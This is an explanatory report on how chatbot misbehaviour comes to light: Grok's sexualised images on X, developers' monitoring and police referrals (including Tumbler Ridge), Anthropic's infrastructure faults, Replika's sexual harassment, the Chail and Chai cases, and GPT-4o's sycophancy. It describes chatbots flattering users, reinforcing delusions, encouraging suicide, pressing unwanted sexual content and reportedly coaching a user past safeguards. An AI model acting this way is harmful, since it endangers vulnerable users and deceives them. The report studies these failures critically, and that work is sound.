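Nobody had to uncover this misbehaviour, because Musk had advertised the feature himself and the people in the pictures could see the images Grok had made of them. On January 5 one woman wrote under a sexualised image of herself, "Immediately delete this." The same day Ofcom, the British media regulator, contacted X and gave it until January 9 to explain how it was protecting users. A European Commission spokesman called the images illegal. Musk responded to public figures' concerns with laughing emojis, according to UNN's *European Commission and UK demand explanations from X over AI-generated sexualized images* (2026), which relays a report by Reuters.

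X first restricted image creation through Grok's account on January 8, limiting it to users who paid for certain features. The number of images fell sharply, but paying users could still create them. On January 14, X announced a wider ban on images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues say the ban applied to anyone who prompted Grok's X account, while IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) says it applied only where such images are illegal. Afterwards, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

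The Times estimated that Grok posted an average of 200,000 sexualised images of women a day between December 31 and January 8. In the model, harm accumulates while a report goes unread. But X had certainly heard about the problem by January 5, so the hundreds of thousands of images Grok posted between then and the first restriction accumulated while the company decided what to do.

X did not need a good filter to stop the abuse, though the difficulty of building one is a possible explanation for the slower response. Restoring an old system prompt is simple, whereas a filter that blocks sexualised edits and allows harmless ones is hard to build, as the leotards suggest. But in July xAI had shut the same account down within a day of a bad update, and on January 8 X substantially cut the number of images just by restricting who could ask for them.

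It seems more likely that the company did not see the images as a fault the way it had seen praise for Hitler. On January 6, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the platform's history, though he did not mention the images. Suzanne Vergnolle takes a harsher view in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), arguing that Grok's safeguards "were removed, or never built", for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Her article is an opinion piece that draws on a forthcoming study and relies partly on allegations in lawsuits.

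The episode also allows a better comparison of public and private surfaces than the July freeze, because the same capability existed on both. X and xAI restricted Grok's X account, which was under public scrutiny, but not its own app and website, where Conger and colleagues found that users could still generate sexual content on January 22. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* also mentions reports that the standalone app was still undressing real people after January 14. A private image is less damaging to the person in the photograph than a public one until somebody shares it, but she is much less likely to know that it exists. Nobody outside the company can sample the app's output as the CCDH sampled the posts.

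### What regulators did next

Ofcom opened a formal investigation on January 12. X faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its global revenue, whichever is greater, and in severe cases a court could block the service in Britain. When X announced the wider ban, Ofcom (2026) called it "a welcome development" but kept the case open. Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, also opened an investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. The European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*.

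These inquiries have moved far more slowly than users on X did. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator's page on the case, still listed it as open on October 14, nine months after it began. That day Ofcom announced that it had moved on to deciding whether X had broken the law. It narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints, because X had changed its systems to keep pornography from users who had not verified their age. X had also met targets for reviewing reports of suspected illegal hate and terrorist content more quickly. However, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites findings reported by Reuters that Grok was still producing sexualised images of people even after users said the subjects did not consent.

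The British inquiry also treats X and the standalone Grok service differently. Ofcom cannot investigate the standalone service for generating illegal images, because the Online Safety Act does not cover that, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. The European Commission's investigation had produced no outcome by December 3, when Vergnolle's article appeared. An EU ban on AI tools for "nudification" took effect the same week. The Digital Services Act requires X to assess the risks of its service each year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports had assessed Grok, and that one had classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

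Public posts gave regulators evidence that would have been hard to get from private chats. Regulators did not need a victim to hand over her chat history, and X could not plausibly deny that the images existed. Public anger probably led X to impose both restrictions sooner, since it announced each one while governments were demanding answers. But people who saw the images could only press X to act, and in January the company took three days after Ofcom first contacted it to impose even a partial limit.

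Publicity was also a large part of the harm to the women and children in the pictures. Strangers had to see an image before they could report it. A faster fix would have spared other people, but it could not have deleted copies that someone had already saved.

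## What developers can see of private conversations

A developer that can look at private conversations can find misbehaviour without waiting for a complaint. Most chatbots run on servers that the developer owns or rents, so every message and reply passes through machines it controls. Whether an employee reads them depends on how long the company keeps the text, what its software searches for and when its rules allow staff to look.

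### From a private message to a human reader

OpenAI's software checks text, images and audio in real time, according to the company's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025). Much of this checking is done by *classifiers*, programs that sort content into categories such as threats or harmless talk.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes what happens when the software flags an exchange. A trained reviewer reads the exchange and the surrounding conversation, and looks at the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer may dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules or pass the case on for closer review. OpenAI closes the account for a serious breach. A few cases go to a deeper investigation, and the company notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Reviewers have limited access to user information and work under confidentiality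 rules.

Neither document gives the threshold score at which a classifier flags a chat, or the number of chats that human reviewers open. With a lower threshold, reviewers would see more of the dangerous conversations, but also many more harmless ones.

OpenAI says its reviewers decide whether the user has broken the rules or may become violent. That is a separate question from whether ChatGPT answered badly. If a chatbot spends weeks agreeing with a peaceful user's delusion, the user has broken no rule, and reviewers may find nothing wrong.

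OpenAI used to handle chats about self-harm differently from chats about harming others. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes an earlier OpenAI statement that chats about harming others went to a small team that could ban accounts. The company flagged chats about self-harm internally so that it could offer safety resources. Under such an arrangement, the self-harm flags in the Raine conversations might not have reached a person.

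Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can open conversations with Claude, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback, according to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Engineers can examine a conversation if the user clicks thumbs-down. The company's safety staff seem to have another way to see conversations. Brinsa, a consultant, writes on his own blog in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026) that Anthropic voluntarily reported two Claude conversations to the police within six weeks and has published no threshold for doing so. If he is right, Anthropic's users know less than OpenAI's about what would lead to a report.

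Staff can review only the text that the company has kept. In the private example above, the first report came after 50 days on average. A developer that deleted chats after 30 days would by then have lost the earliest harmful ones and would have trouble tracing the people involved. Longer storage makes investigation easier but leaves more private text for a hacker to steal or a court to demand.

Governments already request the content of users' conversations. OpenAI received 75 such requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data from 84 accounts in response. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 content requests for the first half of 2026. An investigator who files one usually has a suspect already, so these requests are unlikely to reveal a fault that nobody knew about.

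ChatGPT can also carry signs of risk from one chat to the next. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier warning signs. OpenAI keeps them for a limited, unspecified time, and ChatGPT uses them only for serious concerns. In the company's own tests, the notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. ChatGPT's safe responses improved by 39 per cent in suicide and self-harm scenarios spread over several conversations, though OpenAI does not give the starting rate. The notes guide ChatGPT's next reply, but they do not by themselves alert anyone at OpenAI to an earlier harmful reply.

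### Conversations outside the developer's view

Some customers limit what the developer can see by choosing *zero data retention*, which means the developer does not store their inputs and outputs after processing them. Software can still scan a message while the model is answering it and block an obvious request for help with a weapon. But if staff learn of a subtler fault a month later, they have no old conversations to search, so they cannot tell which of these customers it affected.

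Business contracts can similarly limit what a developer sees. If a shop builds a customer-service bot on a developer's model, the shop may keep the logs, and the contract determines which of them the developer may read. The shop then has to notice most of the faults itself, and it may not know that other businesses have the same problem.

A developer can still read messages that are encrypted on their way to the server, because the server normally has to decrypt them before the model can process them. With hardware-isolated processing, the chip decrypts the text inside a protected area that the operator's staff cannot read, runs the model there and sends back an encrypted reply. The designers can put a classifier in the same area and let out only a warning, but they have to decide in advance what the classifier should look for.

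A model on the user's own computer needs no server, so its developer sees nothing unless the user sends something back.

| Arrangement | What the developer can check during the chat | What it can examine later |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary consumer chat | The text, by software and under some conditions by staff | The stored chat, until the company deletes it |
| Business contract | Whatever the contract allows | Often nothing, if the customer holds the logs |
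| Zero data retention | The text, by software | No stored inputs or outputs |
| Hardware-isolated processing | Only what the designers let out of the protected area | Usually no readable text |
| Model on the user's computer | Nothing | Whatever the user chooses to send |

A developer can keep technical records on its own servers without storing the conversation, such as counts of requests and errors or which machine handled a message. Engineers can use these records to see how far a fault has spread once they know what to count.

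### Three faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, three faults in the infrastructure that runs Claude made its answers worse than usual. Nothing suggests that Claude was misaligned, for example by deceiving anyone or pursuing a harmful aim. The faults are useful here because Anthropic published a detailed timeline of how it found them.

The first fault began on August 5, when Anthropic's system started sending about 0.8 per cent of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not tell their complaints from the normal variation in feedback. On August 29 a routine change in how the system distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests.

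Anthropic opened an investigation in late August because complaints persisted and became more frequent. It deployed a fix on September 4, 30 days after the fault began, and finished the rollout on its own platform by September 16.

The second fault made Claude produce very unlikely text, such as a Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer. It began on August 25, and Anthropic reversed the change responsible on September 2, eight days later. The less obvious routing error took 30 days to fix, but it was rare until August 29, and Anthropic fixed it six days after it became common. How obvious each fault was may therefore have mattered less than the gap between eight and 30 days suggests.

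Under the model of reporting above, a fault in one request out of 125 should bring in complaints almost at once, and this one did. Recognising a pattern in the complaints took weeks. The fault also tended to affect the same users repeatedly, rather than striking at random as in the model, because once the system had sent a user's request to the wrong server, it was likely to send the follow-up requests there too. Some people got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing, so their reports contradicted each other. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

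Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also kept engineers from examining problematic conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Anthropic acknowledges that these controls made the faults harder to identify and reproduce, but does not estimate how much delay they caused.

Limits on engineers' access to conversations cannot explain the whole delay. The third fault was in software that translates the model's calculations for Google's chips, which sometimes discarded the most likely next word. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the behaviour changed when engineers switched on their debugging tools, so they might have failed to reproduce the problem even with the full conversation. They also did not immediately connect the surge in complaints on August 29 with that day's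 traffic change, although doing so did not require reading anybody's chats.

Most of Anthropic's remedies don't require reading more conversations. The company promised better tools for investigating users' reports without sacrificing privacy. It also added tests for unexpected characters, developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run quality checks continuously on its customer-facing systems. Such tests work well when engineers know what a correct answer looks like, but they are less likely to catch a chatbot that gradually encourages one person's delusion over hundreds of messages.

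### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge attack

A developer may also see a warning in a private chat and tell nobody outside the company. On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and a teaching assistant at a nearby school before taking her own life. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June.

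O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" it required for a police referral.

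OpenAI also told a local radio station that it tries not to over-enforce its policies because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and raises privacy concerns, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). Employees contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after learning of the attack, The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* reports. The police therefore heard about the account roughly eight months after OpenAI's reviewers did. The public learned of it ten days after the attack, when the Wall Street Journal broke the story.

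Van Rootselaar continued to use ChatGPT after the ban through a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching repeat offenders missed. The company found the account only after her name became public.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with mental-health, behavioural and law-enforcement experts "several months ago" to refine its referral criteria. The new criteria allow for users who may be about to commit violence even though they never mention a target, a method or a time. OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025 if these criteria had applied then. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* notes that the company did not answer questions about exactly when the changes took effect. If they took effect before February 10, OpenAI could have used the new criteria to reassess accounts it had already banned, but O'Leary's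 letter does not mention doing so.

The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of its automated thresholds. Solomon responded that he had not yet seen a detailed plan for these changes, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. DW reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police.

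Outsiders took much longer to learn what ChatGPT had said to her. As of late February, OpenAI had not shared the conversation, including ChatGPT's replies, with the public or the Canadian government. An American journalist revealed parts of it in September. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) says that the chatbot had taught the attacker how to get around its own safeguards. If so, the model itself had misbehaved, and the public did not find out until seven months after the attack. O'Leary's letter covers the review of the user's conduct but does not discuss the chatbot's replies.

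British Columbia sued OpenAI in California that month, alleging that it had failed to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Nobody can know whether a warning would have prevented the attack. The police had already dealt with Van Rootselaar over her mental health, and the gaming platform Roblox had also banned her. Posts attributed to her on a website devoted to gore and death contained warning signs.

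OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It did not say how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February, so 200 referrals would be about one for every 4.5 million weekly users. This rate is of little use for judging how accurately OpenAI identifies dangerous users, because nobody outside the company knows how many users were dangerous or how many referrals were mistaken.

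As evidence that referrals work, OpenAI linked to a report about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The farmer was released on August 13 after 54 days in detention, under electronic monitoring and with a ban on approaching his son. His detention therefore began around June 20, so the referral probably came before the quarter OpenAI was describing. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI handed over only his queries, without ChatGPT's replies. Without the replies, investigators could not tell whether the chatbot had discouraged or encouraged him.

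### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

OpenAI can also alert people who know the user. Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their account to a teenager's if the teenager agrees. They cannot read the chats by default, but OpenAI may notify them if its software and trained reviewers find signs of serious self-harm. OpenAI also notifies parents if a linked account breaks its rules on violence, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.

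OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar option for adults. A user names another adult, who has a week to accept. If the software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team then reviews the case, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in. The message does not include any of the chat.

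OpenAI has published little evidence of how well either system works. It reported "encouraging engagement" with parental controls but gave no numbers. When it announced Trusted Contact, it acknowledged that an alert may not reflect exactly what someone is going through, but it didn't include an error rate. To judge either system, outsiders would need to know how many alerts were mistaken and how many crises triggered no alert.

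An alert brings another person into a private situation, which may help the user a great deal, but it is much less useful for correcting the chatbot. The parent or friend hears only about cases that the software and the reviewers have already noticed, so the alert does not reveal cases they miss. It also leaves out the conversation, so the recipient cannot see whether ChatGPT made matters worse unless the user shows them.

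### The case for leaving chats unread

Every extra check on private chats has a downside for users who have done nothing wrong. Some people tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, abuse or an addiction because they believe nobody else will find out. If they expect an employee to read their chats, they may say less, and the chatbot then has less information to answer with. However, being candid helps only if the chatbot responds well. If the Raines' allegations are true, their son might have been safer if a person had also been reading his chats.

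False alarms are another problem. Suppose one user in a million is planning an attack and the software wrongly flags one innocent user in a thousand. Even if it catches every attacker, it will flag about a thousand innocent people for each one. Better classifiers can reduce that number. In November 2026 OpenAI presented a tool for detecting images of child sexual abuse that, in early tests, flagged 48 per cent fewer images but found just as many abusive ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*. At least 48 per cent of the images flagged by the earlier method were therefore false alarms. Threats in conversation may be harder to judge than images, since a novelist can write the same words as someone planning an attack.

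To guard against false alarms, OpenAI has a person check each case before it contacts anybody. That should spare many innocent users a visit from the police. But the reviewer has to read the surrounding conversation to understand a flag, so innocent users still lose some privacy and may never know it.

Monitoring could also deter people from seeking help, especially if they think a chatbot might call the police. A developer can reduce that fear by keeping the police out of self-harm cases where possible and by letting users choose whom it contacts, as Trusted Contact does. Choosing a contact only helps people who have someone to name, and the most isolated users may have no one.

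Neither side can easily measure the harm it worries about. A developer that does not look at chats will miss some users who are in danger. If it does look, it can count its flags and referrals, but not the people who decided to say nothing. Some of those people may talk to a friend or a doctor instead, while others may switch to a model on their own computer, where no developer can see warning signs or bad replies.

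## Early companion apps: Replika and Chai

A *companion app* is a chatbot designed to act as a friend, partner or character. The conversations usually pass through the developer's servers, as ChatGPT conversations do, but misbehaviour in them is harder to find. They can go on for weeks, and a reply that looks harmless alone may be dangerous given what the user said ten days earlier. Users also often become attached to the character. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a girlfriend may be too ashamed to show anyone the chat, or may keep quiet for fear that the company will change the character.

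Small companies ran Replika and Chai, two of the best-known early companion apps, for millions of users. The developer of such an app may struggle to say what counts as a fault, since a sexual message that one paying user wants can shock another.

At first the public saw mainly what users chose to post. *Men are creating AI girlfriends, verbally abusing them, and bragging about it* (Taylor, 2022) described Replika users who boasted on Reddit about abusing their chatbots. A year later, the press reported that the chatbots harassed their users.

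### Unwanted sexual messages on Replika

The American company Luka released Replika in 2017 and promoted it as a caring companion. Users could pay for romantic and sexual role-play. On January 12, 2023, the blog We Hunted the Mammoth (2023) reported that even the free "friend" version flirted aggressively with some people, and that one-star reviewers in Apple's App Store were accusing the paid version of sexual harassment. The blog drew on Vice's *‘My AI Is Sexually Harassing Me’* (2023). According to Futurism's summary of the Vice report, people had complained of unwanted attention for almost two of Replika's five years, but many of the one-star reviews were from the most recent month.

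For *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 English reviews of Replika written on the American Google Play Store between September 2017 and October 2023. They found complaints of sexual harassment from 2017 onwards.

The researchers first removed 51,730 reviews that were too short to be useful or too long to process cheaply. A program that judges the tone of a text then picked out 35,105 negative ones. Two people labelled 500 reviews by hand, using a written definition of online sexual harassment, and agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4 matched their labels slightly better than GPT-3.5, but it cost far more, so the researchers used GPT-3.5 for the full set. It flagged 1,040 reviews. The annotators read them all and rejected 240, which left 800.

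That figure is probably too low. The annotators checked the flagged reviews but not the roughly 34,000 others, so the count omits any complaint the model missed. Earlier filtering had also removed the longest reviews, which may have described the chats in most detail, and any complaint in a review that the program classified as positive overall.

The researchers sorted the 800 complaints by what had happened, and one review could fall into several groups:

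| Complaint | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Sexual behaviour that continued despite objections | 177 |
| Unwanted sexual photos, or requests for the user's photos | 106 |
| Sexual approaches that led to an offer of a paid subscription | 93 |
| Failed safety measures, such as downvoting, saying "stop" or choosing a "friend" or "brother" setting | 85 |
| Sexual behaviour very early in the conversation | 79 |
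| Disturbing role-play | 23 |
| Too little detail to tell | 317 |

Twenty-one of the reviewers said they were minors. Nobody could check the reviewers' accounts against the chats, and about 40 per cent of the accounts were too vague to classify. Still, so many strangers are unlikely to have independently misread or invented the same behaviour.

The reviews are a poor guide to prevalence. Replika had more than 10 million registered users by October 2024, so 800 complaints amount to fewer than one per 12,500 users. If one in 500 affected users left such a review, as assumed in the private example above, 400,000 people were affected. The real number could be much lower or higher.

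The timing of the complaints suggests that Luka's own decisions caused part of the problem. In September 2022 Luka let Replika's avatars send selfies, and complaints surged. In December it extended erotic selfies to male avatars, and the monthly share of reviews complaining of harassment peaked at 2.97 per cent. These dates come from an update log that users compiled, and other things may have changed in the same months. Some reviewers described receiving a blurred, apparently sexual picture followed by an advertisement for the premium plan. If Luka intended that sequence, the complaints were about a sales technique, and noticing them would not by itself have led the company to stop.

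Luka also had signals from inside the app. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), a decision by Italy's data protection authority, summarises a letter in which the company explained its data collection. Users could mark a reply with one of six reactions, including "offensive". Luka collected these reactions, along with snippets of the surrounding conversation, and used them to refine its model. Possibly no employee asked why users were clicking "offensive". The public evidence does not show when anyone at Luka first recognised the pattern, so outsiders cannot calculate the detection delay.

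The disclosure delay was about five years when measured from the first complaints to the press reports of January 2023, but only about four months when measured from the arrival of the selfie feature. Confirmed complaints make up about one in 190 of all the reviews, so a casual reader could have taken them for isolated oddities. But anyone could have searched the reviews for words such as "sexual" without access to private chats. The systematic count by Namvarpour and colleagues appeared more than two years after the scandal.

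### The Italian order and the fine

About three weeks after the Vice report, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) ordered Luka to immediately stop processing the data of users in Italy. The Italian authority's order cites journalists' tests of the app, complaints in the two main app stores about sexual content, and the authority's own checks. Users had to give only a name, an email address and a gender to open an account. The app did not block users who then said they were underage, and the chatbot gave them replies that the authority considered clearly unsuitable for children.

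The authority could establish all this without obtaining anyone's chat history, because an outsider can test a private chatbot by opening an account. Such a test shows what the app can say to a child but not how many children have received similar replies.

The laws on companion chatbots that some places now have did not exist yet, so the authority relied on data protection law. It found that Luka's privacy policy did not properly explain how the company used personal data, particularly children's. It also ruled out a contract as the legal basis for using children's data, because Italian law does not let minors make such contracts. These failings were serious, but they were different from the adults' complaint that the chatbot persisted after they said no.

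Luka promptly blocked Replika in Italy. The company told the authority that it did not offer the service to minors, that it had given the app Apple's highest age rating and that it strictly limited its staff's access to personal data. It also promised better moderation and more reliable age checks. Outside Italy, it restricted sexual features, and harassment complaints in the reviews fell significantly.

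Many paying users had not wanted that change. Mozilla Foundation's *Replika* says the change left some subscribers heartbroken, and Vice later reported mental-health crises among users who had come to depend on the role-play. Luka restored sexual chat for existing users. It told the authority that people active on February 1, 2023 could have such conversations but new users could not.

Users were also attached to Replika for its emotional support. Namvarpour and colleagues cite studies in which companion chatbots reduced stress and anxiety and gave people a safe place to talk about themselves. Some of the 800 complaints came from people who had valued Replika. Twenty-four reviewers said its sexual behaviour had undermined the support they got from it, and 20 recalled more meaningful conversations in the past. A developer would miss these benefits if it counted only complaints, and could miss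 the harassment if it listened mainly to its most devoted customers.

In June 2023 the authority agreed to suspend its order if Luka met several conditions, including an age check at registration and a plan for letting users flag inappropriate replies. Luka said in July that it had complied. In its final decision in April 2025, 26 months after the emergency order, the authority fined Luka €5 million (Garante privacy, *AI*, press release, 2025). It confirmed that Luka had no age verification when the emergency order was issued, and said the system introduced since then was deficient in several respects. It also opened a new investigation into how Luka trained its model. Legal proceedings against the decision were pending at the time.

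### Jaswant Singh Chail's messages

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he had come to kill the Queen. For more than three weeks he had been talking to a Replika companion he called Sarai.

*Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) gives dated extracts from the conversations. Chail joined Replika on December 2 and told Sarai on December 5 that he was an assassin. On December 13 he asked whether she thought he was mad, and she said she did not. On December 17 he wrote that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. On December 22 he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and Sarai reassured him that this would be all right.

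But when Chail said on December 11 that he would probably die, Sarai told him that his purpose was to live. On Christmas Eve he said he would die the next day. Sarai replied that she would not allow it, but went along with the idea that death would unite them. Chail later told the police that while hiding in the grounds he had remembered the remark about his purpose, and had given himself up because of it.

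Chail told a psychiatrist that he had conceived the plan in early 2021, and he bought the crossbow on November 9, more than three weeks before he joined Replika, so the chatbot did not give him the idea. He had experienced what he described as angels since primary school and came to believe that Sarai, the chatbot, was one of them. Dr Brown, a psychiatrist who treated him, thought that being lonely and suicidal would have made him particularly vulnerable to the encouragement the chatbot appeared to have given. Chail told Brown that the prospect of joining Sarai in the afterlife had been quite a big motivation.

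Chail had written in his journal that he had lied to almost everyone except Sarai. His family thought he was leaving to train with the Royal Marines. Sarai, a chatbot, was therefore the only one he had told about the plan in advance. Luka would have had 20 days to notice between his first mention of being an assassin and his arrest. But a classifier might have struggled to pick him out, because plenty of harmless users probably claim to be assassins on an app built for role-play.

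Chail mentioned Replika to hospital staff on December 26, the day after his arrest, but they could not correct the chatbot, so the detection delay continued. The messages became widely known in 2023. Chail pleaded guilty that February, and the judge later heard psychiatric evidence over six days to determine his mental state. On October 5, the judge sentenced him to nine years in prison with a further five on licence. This was exactly 22 months after Chail's first message about being an assassin, although some of the evidence had come out in earlier hearings.

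Press summaries tended to report only the more striking part of the story. The BBC report *Man jailed in UK's first treason case for 40 years* (Lee, 2023) describes Sarai as a "girlfriend" who encouraged the plot. The extracts support that, but they also contain the reply that Chail credited with stopping him.

### The Belgian man and Chai

The Chai case became public through the widow of a Belgian health researcher in his thirties who had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations on the app. La Libre published the story on March 28, 2023, in *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza*. The newspaper called him Pierre and his wife Claire to protect their two young children.

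Pierre had grown increasingly anxious about climate change over about two years and withdrawn from his family. He told Claire that Eliza was a chatbot, and at first she paid little attention. He typed more and more over the weeks, but she and her relatives understood what the conversations were about only after his death, when they found them saved on his computer and phone.

La Libre read the logs and found that the chatbot almost always agreed with Pierre's reasoning. It also told him that his wife and children were dead. The Markup (2023) reports that towards the end he suggested sacrificing himself if Eliza would save humanity through AI, and that the chatbot encouraged him when he expressed suicidal thoughts. Many of the earlier replies may have looked merely sympathetic when read individually.

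The family reached the press partly by luck. Claire's father saw Mieke De Ketelaere, a Belgian AI expert, on television calling for more accountability from technology companies. He emailed her, and she met the family and put them in touch with La Libre. The Brussels Times reported that the family also spoke with Mathieu Michel, Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, the week before La Libre published the story. Claire would not give the date of her husband's death, but she had been a widow for a few weeks, so the public probably learned of the conversations two or three months after they began.

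Chai Research, the company behind the app, changed it quickly after learning of the death. Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (March 30, 2023) quotes its co-founder William Beauchamp as saying that staff had "worked around the clock" from the moment they heard. They added a helpful text meant to appear beneath any discussion of something unsafe. Beauchamp sent Vice a picture of the feature, in which a chatbot answered a question about suicide with a hotline.

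Vice's journalists then tried the app. When they explicitly asked for help with suicide, it still produced very harmful replies with little prompting. The company had released a visible change within about two days of the newspaper story, and possibly sooner after hearing of the death, but had not reliably stopped the behaviour. The change added a warning beneath the reply without altering the reply itself.

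Chai's founders built their model by further training GPT-J, an open-source model from the research group EleutherAI, but they did not blame EleutherAI. The other co-founder, Thomas Rianlan, told Vice that Chai was responsible for making the model "more emotional, fun and engaging". Beauchamp said the app had five million users, some of whom wanted to marry their chatbots, and that the company was working hard to minimise harm. The emotional replies presumably attracted many of those users, which gave Chai a commercial reason to keep such replies.

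The logs prove what the chatbot wrote, but not that Pierre would have lived without it. Claire was convinced he would have, and the psychiatrist he saw occasionally believed so too. However, Pierre had gone through a difficult period a year earlier, before he used the app, when Claire urged him to seek emergency care. The psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep him or prescribe treatment.

Vice's journalists could show that the app still gave dangerous answers after the change, but they could not repeat Pierre's six weeks of conversation with the same chatbot. Chai let users create characters with their own instructions, and a search for "Eliza" brought up several with different personalities.

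### Reviews, regulator, court and relative

Somebody outside the company brought each of these cases to public attention. The delays differ widely, partly because they start from different events.

| Route | Delay | What it could prove | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| App-store reviews of Replika | About five years from the first complaints to the press reports; about four months from the selfie feature | Many users independently made similar complaints | What the chatbot had written, and how many users it affected |
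| Italian authority | About three weeks from the press reports to the order | Replika had no age check and did not block self-declared minors | How many minors had received unsuitable replies |
| Court case against Chail | Up to 22 months from the first message about an assassin | The wording and dates of messages, with psychiatric evidence | Whether he would have acted without the chatbot |
| Pierre's widow | Probably two or three months from his first chat | What one chatbot wrote over six weeks | Whether the chatbot caused his death, and how often others received similar replies |

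The authority took three weeks, but it started from problems that reviewers and journalists testing the app had already found. Without their reports, it might not have looked at Replika at all. But its order changed the product in a way that years of one-star reviews apparently had not, because the company risked fines and criminal penalties if it ignored the order.

The court produced the best evidence of the four. Hilliard had dated messages, Chail's account of what they had meant to him, and the opinions of three psychiatrists, which lawyers could challenge. But a criminal court decides what the defendant did and how to sentence him. It did not need to find out whether Sarai's replies were typical of Replika, and it could not make Luka change anything by sentencing Chail.

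Pierre's family was much faster, and its account led to a change at Chai within days. Relatives know what the user was like before, so they can find a pattern that no filter or stranger would detect. To report it, though, they need access to the user's phone or computer and a surviving chat history, and they must be willing to make a private tragedy public. Families in the later Character.AI cases also took their evidence to court.

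Both sets of chat logs came to light because of a death or an arrest. If a companion had only made a user lonelier or more fearful, neither the police nor his relatives would have had a reason to open the chat. He could have left a review, but only if he blamed the chatbot.

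## GPT-4o: flattery noticed in days, delusions in months

In the spring of 2025 ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, began to behave more like a companion. It praised users' ideas, told them it understood them and kept conversations going. This was *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of truth or their interests. Many users saw only absurd flattery, which OpenAI began to correct within days. ChatGPT also reinforced some users' delusions, and OpenAI took months to understand and correct that. Both faults occurred in private chats with the same product, so comparing them is fairer than comparing Grok with the Raine case.

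### The update of April 25

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. Users complained right away that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Another user posted on Reddit that ChatGPT had called a plan to sell "shit on a stick" genius and recommended putting $30,000 into it. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) quotes the reply and links to the prompt, so readers could try it themselves.

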